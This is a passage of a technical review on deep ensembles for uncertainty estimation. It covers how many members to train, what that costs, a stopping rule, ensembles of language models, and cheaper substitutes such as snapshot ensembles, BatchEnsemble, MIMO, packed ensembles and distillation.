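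Random error also affects comparisons between inputs, which users rely on to send the most uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the true variance is twice as large on one input as on another, and the sampling errors on the two are unrelated. With Gaussian outputs, an ensemble of five ranks the two inputs in the wrong order 26% of the time, and an ensemble of twenty about 7% of the time.

Small ensembles are even less reliable when some solutions are rare. If one training run in ten produces a network that gives a different answer from the rest, an ensemble of five will include no such network, and so show no disagreement, 59% of the time. With twenty members, the chance falls to 12%.

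Averages over a whole dataset are steadier than estimates for single inputs, because the random errors on many inputs partly cancel. In a test on tabular data, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) found that entropy-based estimates of uncertainty changed little as the number of members varied from 2 to 50. This doesn't show that the estimate for any one input is as stable, because the members are the only sample available for that input.

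## What it costs to choose the number of members

Each new member improves predictions less than the last but adds about as much computation. Someone training an ensemble has to decide when the gain no longer justifies the extra computation. Measuring that gain can take more training runs than training the ensemble itself.

### The price of one more member

Each member must be trained separately, stored and run on every new input, so the computation and storage an ensemble needs grow in proportion to M. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, measured this for an ensemble of eight small networks that identified industrial parts in images. The ensemble took eight times as long as one network to train and to make predictions, and it stored eight times as many weights. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 98.5%, and the NLL fell from 0.105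 to 0.044.

An ensemble of M networks can take more than M times as long to make a prediction as a single network. Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*, timed networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street photograph. One network took 18 milliseconds, and an ensemble of ten took 668, 37 times as long. Ten dropout passes through one network took 177 milliseconds, so most of the ensemble's extra time probably came from handling ten separate networks. A camera that delivers 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, enough for the single network but not for the ensemble.

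Parallel training shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. If one run takes ten hours, training five members takes 50 machine-hours, whether on one machine for 50 hours or on five machines for ten. The members are trained once but must run on every new input, so in a heavily used system, prediction may limit M long before training does.

### Why there is usually no best M

Developers choose most training settings by looking for the value with the lowest validation loss. The best step size, for example, lies between steps so small that the network learns slowly and steps so large that training becomes unstable. Ensemble size has no such middle value, because when all members are trained in the same way, the expected NLL never rises as M grows. A search for the lowest expected NLL therefore ends at the largest ensemble tested. If someone tests sizes 1 to 10 and finds the lowest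 NLL at 8, members 9 and 10 probably had unlucky seeds.

A search can still find the point where another member improves the ensemble too little to justify the extra computation. M can also have a best value when the metric is accuracy or calibration error, which the convexity proof does not cover, or when the members must share a fixed amount of memory or training.

### Counting the training runs

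Training a separate ensemble for every size from 1 to 10 takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ runs, and going up to 20 takes 210. Most of these runs are unnecessary, because adding one new network to an ensemble of five makes an ensemble of six. Ten networks are enough to score every size up to 10, by scoring the first network alone, then the first two together, and so on.

Reusing networks also makes the comparison between neighbouring sizes more precise. Suppose each member's seed contributes an independent random amount with variance $s^2$ to the loss, and the ensemble's loss contains the average of these amounts. The measured difference between ensembles of $M$ and $M+1$ members then has variance

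$$\text{separate: } s^2\,\frac{2M+1}{M(M+1)}, \qquad \text{sharing } M \text{ members: } s^2\,\frac{1}{M(M+1)}$$

When ensembles of 5 and 6 networks share members, the variance of the difference in their scores is 11 times smaller than with separate ensembles, because most of the random variation from the seeds affects both and cancels. Separate ensembles would need 11 comparisons of 11 networks each to match that precision, or 121 training runs instead of 6.

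A single pool of ten networks is still not enough to measure how much the result would change with ten new seeds. Measuring this variation directly requires several ensembles with no members in common. Twenty such ensembles of five take 100 training runs, and the standard deviation estimated from them has a relative standard error of about 16%. Twenty ensembles of ten take 200 runs.

Careful studies of ensemble size can require training more than a thousand networks, which few developers could do if the networks were large. For their 2022 simulations, Schulz and colleagues trained 40 networks of each of three kinds and repeated this 50 times, for a total of 6,000 per scenario. For wind gusts, they trained 100 networks of each kind for each of four forecast times, or 1,200 in all.

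### What overlapping subsets can replace

Ten networks can form 252 different ensembles of five. Averaging the loss over many of these ensembles gives a steadier estimate than using only the first five networks, and it requires almost no extra computation, since a program can store each network's predictions and average them in different combinations.

But all 252 ensembles use the same ten networks. If those networks happen to be unusually good, so are the ensembles, however many of them one averages over. Their spread is also too small. For subsets drawn without replacement from a pool of $N$ networks, the variance of the averaged seed contributions is about

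$$\frac{s^2}{M}\Big(1 - \frac{M}{N}\Big)$$

whereas newly trained ensembles would have a variance of $s^2/M$. With five networks out of ten, the standard deviation is 71% of the true value. With ten out of ten, there is only one subset and the apparent spread is zero.

*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) shows how common this situation is. Hauptvogel and Igel trained pools of 30 networks for each CIFAR task, 50 for film reviews and 10 for retinal images. Their experiments took about 320 days of GPU time. For each ensemble size, they drew five random ensembles from the pool and reported the mean and standard deviation. Many of their results are for ensembles that contain 80% of the pool. With 24 networks drawn from a pool of 30, any two ensembles share at least 18 members. By the formula above, the standard deviation would be only about 45% of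 that for newly trained ensembles.

The brain-imaging study by Petiton and colleagues used larger pools of 90 networks for each training method and drew 100,000 subsets with replacement for every ensemble size. Drawing that many subsets makes the random error from subset selection negligible, but the results still depend on only 90 training runs per method. If "with replacement" means that one network could appear several times in the same ensemble, a nominal ensemble of 40 contained about 32 different networks on average.

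Varying the subset of networks also doesn't measure the uncertainty caused by a small test set. Petiton and colleagues tested on 131 people for bipolar disorder and 133 for schizophrenia. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 measured on 131 people has a standard error of about 4 points, far more than the differences of less than 1 point between large ensembles. Comparing ensembles on the same people cancels part of this error, but measuring how much remains would require new test subjects.

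### The best training settings depend on M

Reusing one pool for ensembles of different sizes can be a mistake, because networks trained for a small ensemble are often not the right ones for a large ensemble. Regularisation reduces the random part of a network's error but adds a systematic error, and averaging reduces only the random part.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 and an unregularised network predicts 1 plus random noise of variance 1. Regularisation multiplies the prediction by $1-r$, pulling it towards zero. The expected squared error of an ensemble is then

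$$r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{M}$$

which is lowest at $r = 1/(M+1)$. A single network does best with $r = 0.5$, where its error is 0.50. Five members with that setting have an error of 0.30, but with $r = 1/6$ they would have an error of only 0.17. A single network with $r = 1/6$ has an error of 0.72, so someone tuning one network would reject the setting that is best for five. With $r = 0.5$, even an infinite ensemble has an error of 0.25.

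*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested this with four kinds of network by varying the weight decay, which sets how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. For an image classifier, a graph network and a simple feedforward network, the weight decay with the lowest validation NLL tended to fall as the ensemble grew, but it stayed the same for a network that reads sequences in both directions.

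If the training settings have to change with M, each new combination of settings needs a new pool of networks. Trying three values of weight decay and three training lengths, with ten networks for each combination, takes 90 runs instead of ten.

### Ensembles of language models when text is scarce

The dependence on M made a clear difference in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a study of how to train language models when text is limited but computation is not. The researchers trained each network many times over on the same 200 million tokens (words or word fragments) of web text.

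They began with single networks of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion weights, and tuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay separately for each size. The largest networks needed a weight decay of 3.2, compared with the usual 0.1. With this tuning, the loss (the average NLL per token) fell steadily as the networks grew. A curve fitted to these losses levelled off at 3.43, the projected limit for a single network as its size keeps increasing.

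The alternative was to keep each network at 300 million weights and average the logits of several. One such network had a loss of 3.57, and adding members lowered the loss toward a projected limit of 3.34, below 3.43. Three members were enough to beat 3.43. They also had fewer weights in total than the largest single network in the study and a lower loss than that network's 3.47 or so on the fitted curve. The members have to be large enough, since ensembles of networks with 150 million weights had a projected limit worse than 3.43. Increasing both the size and the number of members gave a projected limit of 3.17.

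All the 300-million-weight members so far used the settings best for a single network. The researchers then trained ensembles of up to five members with other settings and projected the limit for each. The best settings raised the number of passes from 16 to 32 and cut the weight decay from 1.6 to 0.8, which lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Each member overfits more with these settings, and its own loss rises from 3.57 to 3.71.

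The first and last rows of the table come from the study. The other rows are based on the assumption that both curves follow $c + b/M$, which is close to the shape the researchers found.

| Members | Settings tuned for one network | Settings tuned for a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| No limit | 3.34 | 3.27 |

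The curves cross at about three members. The researchers measured a loss of 3.32 for eight members with the ensemble settings, close to the value in the table. Those settings double the training time per member, so a fair comparison gives the other ensemble twice as many members. In that comparison, the ensemble settings become worthwhile when there is enough compute for more than about nine ordinary training runs.

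Doubling the passes and halving the weight decay worked for almost every combination of network size and amount of text in the study. The exception was the largest network trained on the least text, where halving the weight decay did not help. Such a rule saves many runs, because a developer can tune one network and then adjust the result.

The projected limits are uncertain, and the researchers advise treating them as rough estimates. The single-network curve was fitted to only four network sizes, and the largest network had fewer layers than the next largest, which may have limited its performance. However, refitting that curve with other seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, and the ensemble curve hardly changed whether the fit used up to four members or up to eight.

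Lower loss does not always mean better results on a given task. The researchers also continued training an existing 3-billion-weight model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three sets of maths problems was 35.8% for one model, 38.8% for two, 40.4% for four and 40.6% for eight. On one of the sets, accuracy fell from 46.1% with four members to 45.3% with eight.

#### Compressing the ensemble into one network

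Distillation can remove the extra storage and computation an ensemble needs to make predictions. In one experiment, researchers generated text from eight members with 2.4 billion weights in total, then trained a new network of 300 million weights on one part real text to nine parts generated text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the computation per prediction. Generating the text from individual members worked better than generating it from their averaged predictions.

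Distilling a single network produced much of this improvement. The researchers generated text from one network, mixed it with real text, and trained a new network of the same size on the mixture. The new network's loss was 3.43, a reduction about two thirds as large as the one from distilling eight members, although the eight-member version also trained on more text.

Distillation adds to the computation needed for training. Eight members that each make 32 passes process about 54 billion tokens, and the new network processed another 33 billion. The total is about 26 times what the best ordinary network needed, not counting the computation used to generate text. The new network produces only one prediction for each input, so a user can no longer measure disagreement among members.

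### Dividing a fixed amount of training

Sometimes the total amount of training is fixed, so adding members leaves less training for each. Hauptvogel and Igel tested this case by dividing a total of $B$ epochs (passes through the training data) among $M$ networks, giving each $B/M$ epochs, rounded down. They assumed that the networks have to train one after another, which is the worst case for ensembles.

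The table shows test accuracy in percent. A single network trained for 300 epochs, so the full ensembles of 20 or 24 such networks used 6,000 or 7,200 epochs in total. The ensembles average their members' predictions using weights fitted on held-out data, but equal weights gave nearly the same accuracy for the full ensembles.

| Dataset and network | Single network | Full ensemble | 1,500 epochs in total | 300 epochs in total |
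|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer network | 94.3 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 74.5 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 79.8 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.5 |

With 1,500 epochs, a quarter or less of the full training, three of the four ensembles came within 0.2 percentage points of the full ensemble's accuracy. With 300 epochs, the usual amount for one network, splitting the training among several members did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.4 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. An ensemble can therefore match or beat a single network without extra training, although the storage and computation needed for prediction still grow with M. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether briefly trained members give good probabilities or disagree in useful ways.

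Hauptvogel and Igel also compared these ensembles with published Bayesian ones trained for the same number of epochs, not counting the time the Bayesian methods spent on sampling. The split ensembles were slightly more accurate on film reviews (87.3% against 87.0%) and on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network (93.7% against 93.6%).

#### Training longer as the ensemble grows

When data is scarce, the best training time depends on M. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026), language models trained repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens reached their lowest validation loss after about 9 to 14 passes and then got worse. Averaging several models reduced the rise in loss after that point, so the best stopping point came later. The average of four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same compute. Larger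 models began to overfit after fewer passes.

Yang and colleagues explain the later stopping point with random-feature models. In one of the cases they analyse, the loss of a large ensemble after training time $t$ exceeds its limit by roughly

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt t} + \frac{H\sqrt t}{M}$$

where $J$ and $H$ are constants. The left-hand term is error that all members share and that longer training removes. The other is the members' random error, which grows as they reuse the data and which averaging divides by M. Setting the derivative to zero gives

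$$t = \frac{J}{H}\,M$$

so an ensemble with twice as many members should train each of them twice as long. Total computation is proportional to $M t$, and therefore to $M^2$, which means that quadrupling the budget should double both the number of members and the training time. In the other cases, the best training time grows more slowly than M or levels off. Across all of them, ensemble size should grow at least as fast as training time per member once the budget is large.

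These results assume noise-free outcomes and exactly as many features as training examples, a case where random error is especially large. They agree in direction with the language-model experiments, where large ensembles did best with twice as many passes, but the exact proportions may not hold for real networks.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* treats the whole choice as one problem. Training computation is approximately

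$$C \approx 6\,U N R M$$

where $U$ is the number of different training tokens, $N$ the number of weights per member and $R$ the number of passes. With a fixed amount of text, a developer has to divide the budget between larger members, longer training and more members. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe for single models reached its lowest loss of 3.35 nats at about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and spending more made the loss worse. The new recipe reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 at $10^{20}$. It combined ensembling with better training settings, so ensembling accounts for only part of the gain.

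Finding those settings took a lot of computation, even for single models. The researchers searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of text, model size and number of passes, then fitted formulas to the results. The formulas suggest that a single model needs about 1.6 times as much weight decay when the number of passes doubles. The ensemble settings in *Pre-training under infinite compute* halved the weight decay while doubling the passes. A member of a large ensemble may therefore need only about a third as much weight decay as a single model trained for equally long. This figure is rough because the two studies used different training algorithms.

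### How recommended sizes compare

Published recommendations range from 5 to about 20 members. They come from different tasks and different measures:

| Source | Suggested size | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | 5 by default | Image classification and regression | NLL, Brier score and error |
| Petiton and colleagues | 10 | Diagnosis from brain scans | Area under the ROC curve |
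| Schulz and colleagues | At least 10, little gain beyond 20 | Wind gusts and simulated data | CRPS |
| Landgraf and colleagues | Just over 10 | Pixel classes and distances in street scenes | Reliability of the uncertainty estimates |

The recommendations conflict less than they seem to. If the loss follows $c + b/M$, an ensemble of M networks achieves a fraction $1 - 1/M$ of the greatest possible improvement over a single network, which is 80% for five members, 90% for ten and 95% for twenty. The recommendations are based on similar curves, but the people who made them were willing to use different amounts of computation to gain the rest of the improvement.

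A curve of this shape has no plateau. Doubling $M$ always halves the remaining improvement, and whether a graph looks flat after ten members depends largely on how far it extends and on its vertical scale. In the brain-imaging study, ten networks achieved between 84% and 92% of the improvement that 40 did, depending on the disorder and the training method, while the $1/M$ law predicts 92%. The results are therefore no evidence of a threshold at ten, and if anything the curves levelled off a little more slowly than the law predicts.

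Landgraf and colleagues measured how often the pixels an ensemble marked as certain were correct, and how often it marked wrong pixels as uncertain. Neither measure improved significantly beyond 12 members. Prediction quality may have levelled off later. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 74.35% with two members to just over 76.25% with twenty, and an ensemble of ten in their main comparison scored 75.5%. Both uncertainty measures are averages over many pixels, but measuring disagreement at a single pixel takes more members.

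### A stopping rule

The $c + b/M$ curve gives a direct way to choose M when the training settings are fixed. The next member lowers the expected loss by

$$\frac{b}{M} - \frac{b}{M+1} = \frac{b}{M(M+1)}$$

One can therefore choose the smallest gain $g$ that would justify another member and stop at the first $M$ for which $M(M+1) > b/g$. This $M$ is close to $\sqrt{b/g}$.

For the ImageNet ensembles of 2017, $b$ was 0.184. Suppose a developer wants each new member to lower the NLL by at least 0.005, which means raising the typical probability of the correct class by about 0.5%, for example from 45.0% to 45.2%. The sixth member lowers the expected NLL by $0.184/30 = 0.0061$, but the seventh would lower it by only $0.184/42 = 0.0044$, so the rule gives M = 6.

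Because of the square root, the rule's answer is not very sensitive to $b$ or $g$. If $b$ were 20% lower or higher, the rule would give 5 or 7 members. Halving the required gain to 0.0025 gives 9, and lowering it to 0.001 gives 14.

The fitted curve gives a better estimate of the gain from each added member than the difference between neighbouring measurements. In the ImageNet table, the seventh member lowered the NLL by 0.006 and the eighth by 0.003, so someone relying on the raw differences would have stopped at seven. When differences are this small, rounding or a single seed can change the decision.

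Estimating $b$ needs no separate search. With M networks already trained, one can compare their average individual NLL with the NLL of their ensemble on validation data:

$$b \approx \frac{M}{M-1}\,\big(\text{average NLL of the members} - \text{NLL of the ensemble}\big)$$

A developer can start with two or three networks, estimate $b$, add a member if the predicted gain is large enough, and update the estimate. Every network trained becomes part of the final ensemble, so choosing M = 6 takes six runs instead of 55. If the developer trains networks in parallel, they arrive in batches, and the last batch may contain more networks than the rule requires.

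The rule finds a stopping point on one curve but cannot show whether other training settings would give a better curve. In the language-model study, $b$ was about 0.23 with the single-network settings and 0.44 with the ensemble settings, which take twice as long to train each member. If each added member must lower the loss by at least 0.005 with the single-network settings and 0.01 with the ensemble settings, the rule stops at seven members in both cases. The projected loss is 3.37 with the single-network settings and 3.33 with the ensemble settings, which need twice the total training time.

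The rule also applies only to the averaged prediction, so measuring how much members disagree on individual inputs requires training more members than the rule gives.

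## Cheaper ways to obtain several predictions

Substitutes for a deep ensemble save computing resources by making the members smaller or by having them share weights or a training run. Members that share more usually disagree less. The table gives the approximate resources each substitute needs relative to a single network.

| Method | Training | Storage | Prediction | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
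| Deep ensemble | M | M | M | Data and settings |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | M | M | One training run |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.5 to 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 to M | Most of the weights |
| Several inputs and outputs (MIMO) | 1.5 to M | 1 | 1 to 1.2 | The hidden layers |
| Packed ensemble | 1 | 1 or less | 1 | Data and settings, but each member is narrower |
| Last-layer ensemble | 1 | 1 | 1 | Everything except the last layer |
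| Distillation | More than M | 1 | 1 | One network replaces them all |

### Several members from one training run

Snapshot ensembles save training time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divide a run of $T$ steps into M cycles of length $L = T/M$ and vary the step size within each:

$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\pi\,\big((t-1) \bmod L\big)}{L} + 1\right)$$

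Each training cycle starts with large steps that move the network out of its current minimum and ends with tiny steps that let it settle again. The program saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle and averages the copies' predictions. On CIFAR-100, six cycles cut the error of a 40-layer network from 24.4% to 21.9% with no extra training. Averaging two independent networks gives about the same gain.

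Snapshots are less independent than separately trained networks. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) notes that early snapshots tend to be weak and late ones highly correlated. It lists an NLL of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on CIFAR-100 for five snapshots of a 28-layer WideResNet. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports similar NLLs, 0.114 and 0.666, for four independent networks of that design, but their calibration error was about half that of the snapshots. In Thuy and Benoit's industrial-parts study, eight snapshots had the same NLL as a single network (0.105), and most of them hardly disagreed even about unfamiliar parts.

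### Members that share weights

BatchEnsemble mainly saves storage. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give each layer one weight matrix $W$ and let member $m$ rescale it:

$$W_m = W \circ \big(r_m s_m^\top\big)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and $r_m$ and $s_m$ are vectors specific to member $m$. The matrix $r_m s_m^\top$ has rank one, since every row is a multiple of $s_m$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers. For a ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, four members need about 10% more weights than one network, while a plain ensemble of four needs 300% more.

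A program never has to build the separate matrices, because

$$W_m^\top x = \big(W^\top (x \circ r_m)\big) \circ s_m$$

BatchEnsemble scales the inputs, multiplies by the shared matrix and scales the outputs, which lets it process all members in one batch. The arithmetic still grows with the number of members, so batching saves time only if the processor has spare capacity. Wen and colleagues reported that a BatchEnsemble with four members made predictions three times as fast as a plain ensemble, but Havasi and colleagues found no time saving.

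Havasi and colleagues' method, MIMO (multi-input multi-output), gives one network M inputs and M output layers. During training, the inputs are different random images, and each output layer is trained to label one of them. Features of the other images don't help, so the output layers rely on largely separate parts of the network. To make a prediction, the program uses the same image for all M inputs and averages the outputs. The extra inputs and output layers add 0.03% to the weights of a 28-layer WideResNet and 0.01% to its arithmetic. Training took about as much computation as training a full ensemble, partly because each example appeared several times in its batch.

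The simplest way to share weights is to give a network one input and several output layers. TreeNet, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2015, branches earlier, so each member also has its own final block of layers. The table shows NLLs from Havasi and colleagues, who used a 28-layer WideResNet for the CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. MIMO and TreeNet had three members on CIFAR and two on ImageNet.

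| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.159 | 0.875 | 0.943 | 0.63 |
| Three output layers | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.929 | 0.64 |
| TreeNet | 0.158 | 0.777 | 0.852 | 0.96 |
| MIMO | 0.123 | 0.690 | 0.887 | 0.64 |
| BatchEnsemble, M = 4 | 0.143 | 0.740 | 0.944 | 2.55 |
| Four half-width networks | 0.115 | 0.694 | – | 0.82 |
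| Deep ensemble, M = 4 | 0.114 | 0.666 | 0.877 | 2.54 |

MIMO achieved 80% to 89% of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL, but only about half of it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Separate output layers achieved little of it, and their predictions were nearly identical. TreeNet may lead on ImageNet because it was trained for longer, with 150 passes through the data compared with 90 for the deep ensemble.

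MIMO needs a network with room for several subnetworks. On ImageNet, the 50-layer network could not hold two independent ones, so Havasi and colleagues made the two training inputs identical 60% of the time, which let the subnetworks share features. In Thuy and Benoit's study, the network had only 80,865 weights, and MIMO lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 96.6%. Network size does not fully explain MIMO's poor results, because Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, used the same WideResNet design as Havasi and colleagues and found that MIMO with four members had a worse NLL on CIFAR-10 than a single network (0.234 against 0.200).

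### Conflicting results for BatchEnsemble

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested BatchEnsemble with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Its NLL was 0.230, compared with 0.237 for a single network and 0.152 for a deep ensemble. On images of house numbers, disagreement among its members was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had almost the same weights and almost always chose the same label.

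Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the training signal for the shared weights overwhelms the small differences between members. They rate BatchEnsemble low for calibration and for detecting out-of-distribution data, but they base this rating mainly on the study by Zamyatin and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that study's results.

By contrast, Thuy and Benoit found that BatchEnsemble with eight members had an NLL of 0.050, close to the deep ensemble's 0.044. On unfamiliar parts, its members disagreed about as much as separate networks did. BatchEnsemble took 1.85 times as long to train as one network and about 1.5 times as long to make predictions.

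Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of their conflict with the 2020 results to scale, because Wen and colleagues used wider, deeper networks and trained them longer. Network size alone does not fit the other evidence, since Thuy and Benoit's network was tiny and Laurent and colleagues found no gain with a WideResNet of 36 million weights (0.206 against 0.200 for a single network). Training length may matter more. Wen and colleagues and Thuy and Benoit trained BatchEnsemble for 50% more passes than the single network, and Havasi and colleagues trained it for 25% more. The extra passes may have made the members more different from one another or just produced a better network.

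Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks. Its members can still disagree. Zeros in $r_m$ and $s_m$ switch units off, so four members could each use a different quarter of the units in every hidden layer, but ordinary training does not specifically encourage this. Anyone who plans to rely on disagreement between BatchEnsemble members should first measure how often they choose different labels.

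### Narrow networks packed into one

The four half-width networks in the table have about as many weights as one standard network, and they nearly matched the full deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. Laurent and colleagues build the same idea into a single architecture. A packed ensemble divides the channels of every layer into M groups that never exchange information, so one pass runs M separate narrow networks. If the packed network is $\alpha$ times as wide as the original, each member has $\alpha/M$ of the original width, and the number of weights relative to the original is

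$$M\left(\frac{\alpha}{M}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{M}$$

Setting $\alpha = \sqrt M$ keeps the whole ensemble the size of one network, and $\alpha = M$ gives a full deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues used four members with $\alpha = 2$, and in most tests they reduced the number of weights further by splitting the channels within each member.

With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the packed ensemble had 8.2 million weights, compared with 11.2 million for a single network and 44.7 million for a deep ensemble. Its NLL was 0.178, between the single network's 0.238 and the deep ensemble's 0.156. It matched the deep ensemble's area under the ROC curve for detecting house numbers (91.3%), but had a higher false positive rate at 95% recall (23.2% against 18.0%). The gap in NLL disappeared with larger networks. With 50-layer networks, the packed ensemble's NLL was 0.137 and the deep ensemble's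 was 0.136. With WideResNets, the packed ensemble was slightly better, at 0.133 against 0.143. Its members are as independent as those of a deep ensemble but narrower, which often does little harm when the networks are large and the dataset is this size.

### Output layers trained to disagree

When several output layers share the same features, starting them from different weights does little to make their predictions differ. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, therefore push the predictions apart with the kind of repulsion D'Angelo and Fortuin used. They apply the repulsion to unlabelled images from another source, or to training images with their patches shuffled until the label no longer fits, so that it does not conflict with fitting the ordinary training images.

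The method can add uncertainty estimates to a pretrained network, as long as the network does not map very different inputs to the same features. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) compared it with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles for use on embedded processors, and it made predictions the fastest of the three.

The output layers learn to disagree partly from chosen examples, so they may not disagree on inputs that resemble neither the training data nor the images used for repulsion. Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer ensembles as a class low to medium for detecting out-of-distribution data and medium for calibration, but they infer these ratings largely from the design because few studies have tested these methods directly.

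### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a new network, called the student, to reproduce an ensemble's predictions with less compute, as in the language-model experiments of the previous section. It usually discards the disagreement between members because, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) explains, the student learns to match only their average prediction. For example, the student gets the same target whether two members both predict 50/50 or one predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99.

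Similarly, *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) points out that a regression student with a single Gaussian output fits it to all the members' predictions combined. For the five members with means from 9 to 13 and variance 1, the student would learn a variance of 3, but its output wouldn't show that 2 of this came from disagreement between members. A student that outputs a mixture, with one component for each member, can represent this disagreement separately from the members' own variances.

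In classification, distribution distillation is meant to preserve both the average of the members' predictions and their disagreement. The student outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. Its mean for class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_k$, and a larger $\alpha_0$ means less spread. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a two-class Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has $\alpha_0 = 4.25$. If they give 0.71 and 0.69 instead, the mean is still 0.7, but $\alpha_0$ is about 2,100.

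The student learns by maximising the Dirichlet density of the members' predictions. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the loss, which for one input is

$$-\log\Gamma(\alpha_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k-1)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_{m,k}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The members enter only through their average log-probabilities, so a program can process them one at a time. That was essential in this study, whose sampler produced about 100,000 networks, too many to store.

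Training the student became difficult with many classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) addressed this problem. According to the summary in *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (2021), the solution is to derive a Dirichlet distribution from the ensemble's predictions, then train the student to match it using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.

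A Dirichlet is still a crude summary because, once its mean is fixed, the single number $\alpha_0$ sets the spread for every class. It cannot describe members that agree on the probability of "fox" but disagree on whether "cat" or "dog" is more likely. The student's estimate of disagreement is also an extrapolation for inputs far from the distillation examples, and the members are no longer available to check it.

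### Whether M still has to be chosen

All of these methods still require choosing M, and some make the choice harder. The proof that an ensemble's expected NLL cannot rise with M assumes that adding members leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails for a snapshot ensemble with a fixed training budget, because more members means shorter cycles. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues measured errors of 22.9%, 22.1%, 21.9%, 21.9% and 22.2% for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 members. On ImageNet, two snapshots lowered the error from 24.0% to 23.3%, but with three the error was 24.0% again. MIMO did best with two to four members, because each further member takes capacity from the rest. The members of a packed ensemble also become narrower as M grows if its total size stays fixed.

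These methods have a best value of M, so it makes sense to search for it, but each new value needs a new training run. Each trial takes less compute than training a deep ensemble of the same size, but its members, unlike independently trained networks, cannot be reused in the next trial. Huang and colleagues tested five sizes, which took five full training runs, enough to train a deep ensemble of five networks.

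BatchEnsemble avoids part of this problem because extra members take little capacity from the others, and Thuy and Benoit say that more members generally help. But if the members are nearly identical, adding another brings almost no gain. With distillation, M no longer affects the compute needed for predictions, but you still have to choose how many networks to train before distilling them.

Training an output layer on a fixed pretrained network takes so little compute that a developer could train the 201 members needed to estimate a variance with a standard error of 10%. This would measure precisely how much the output layers disagree, but any error in the features they share would affect them all.
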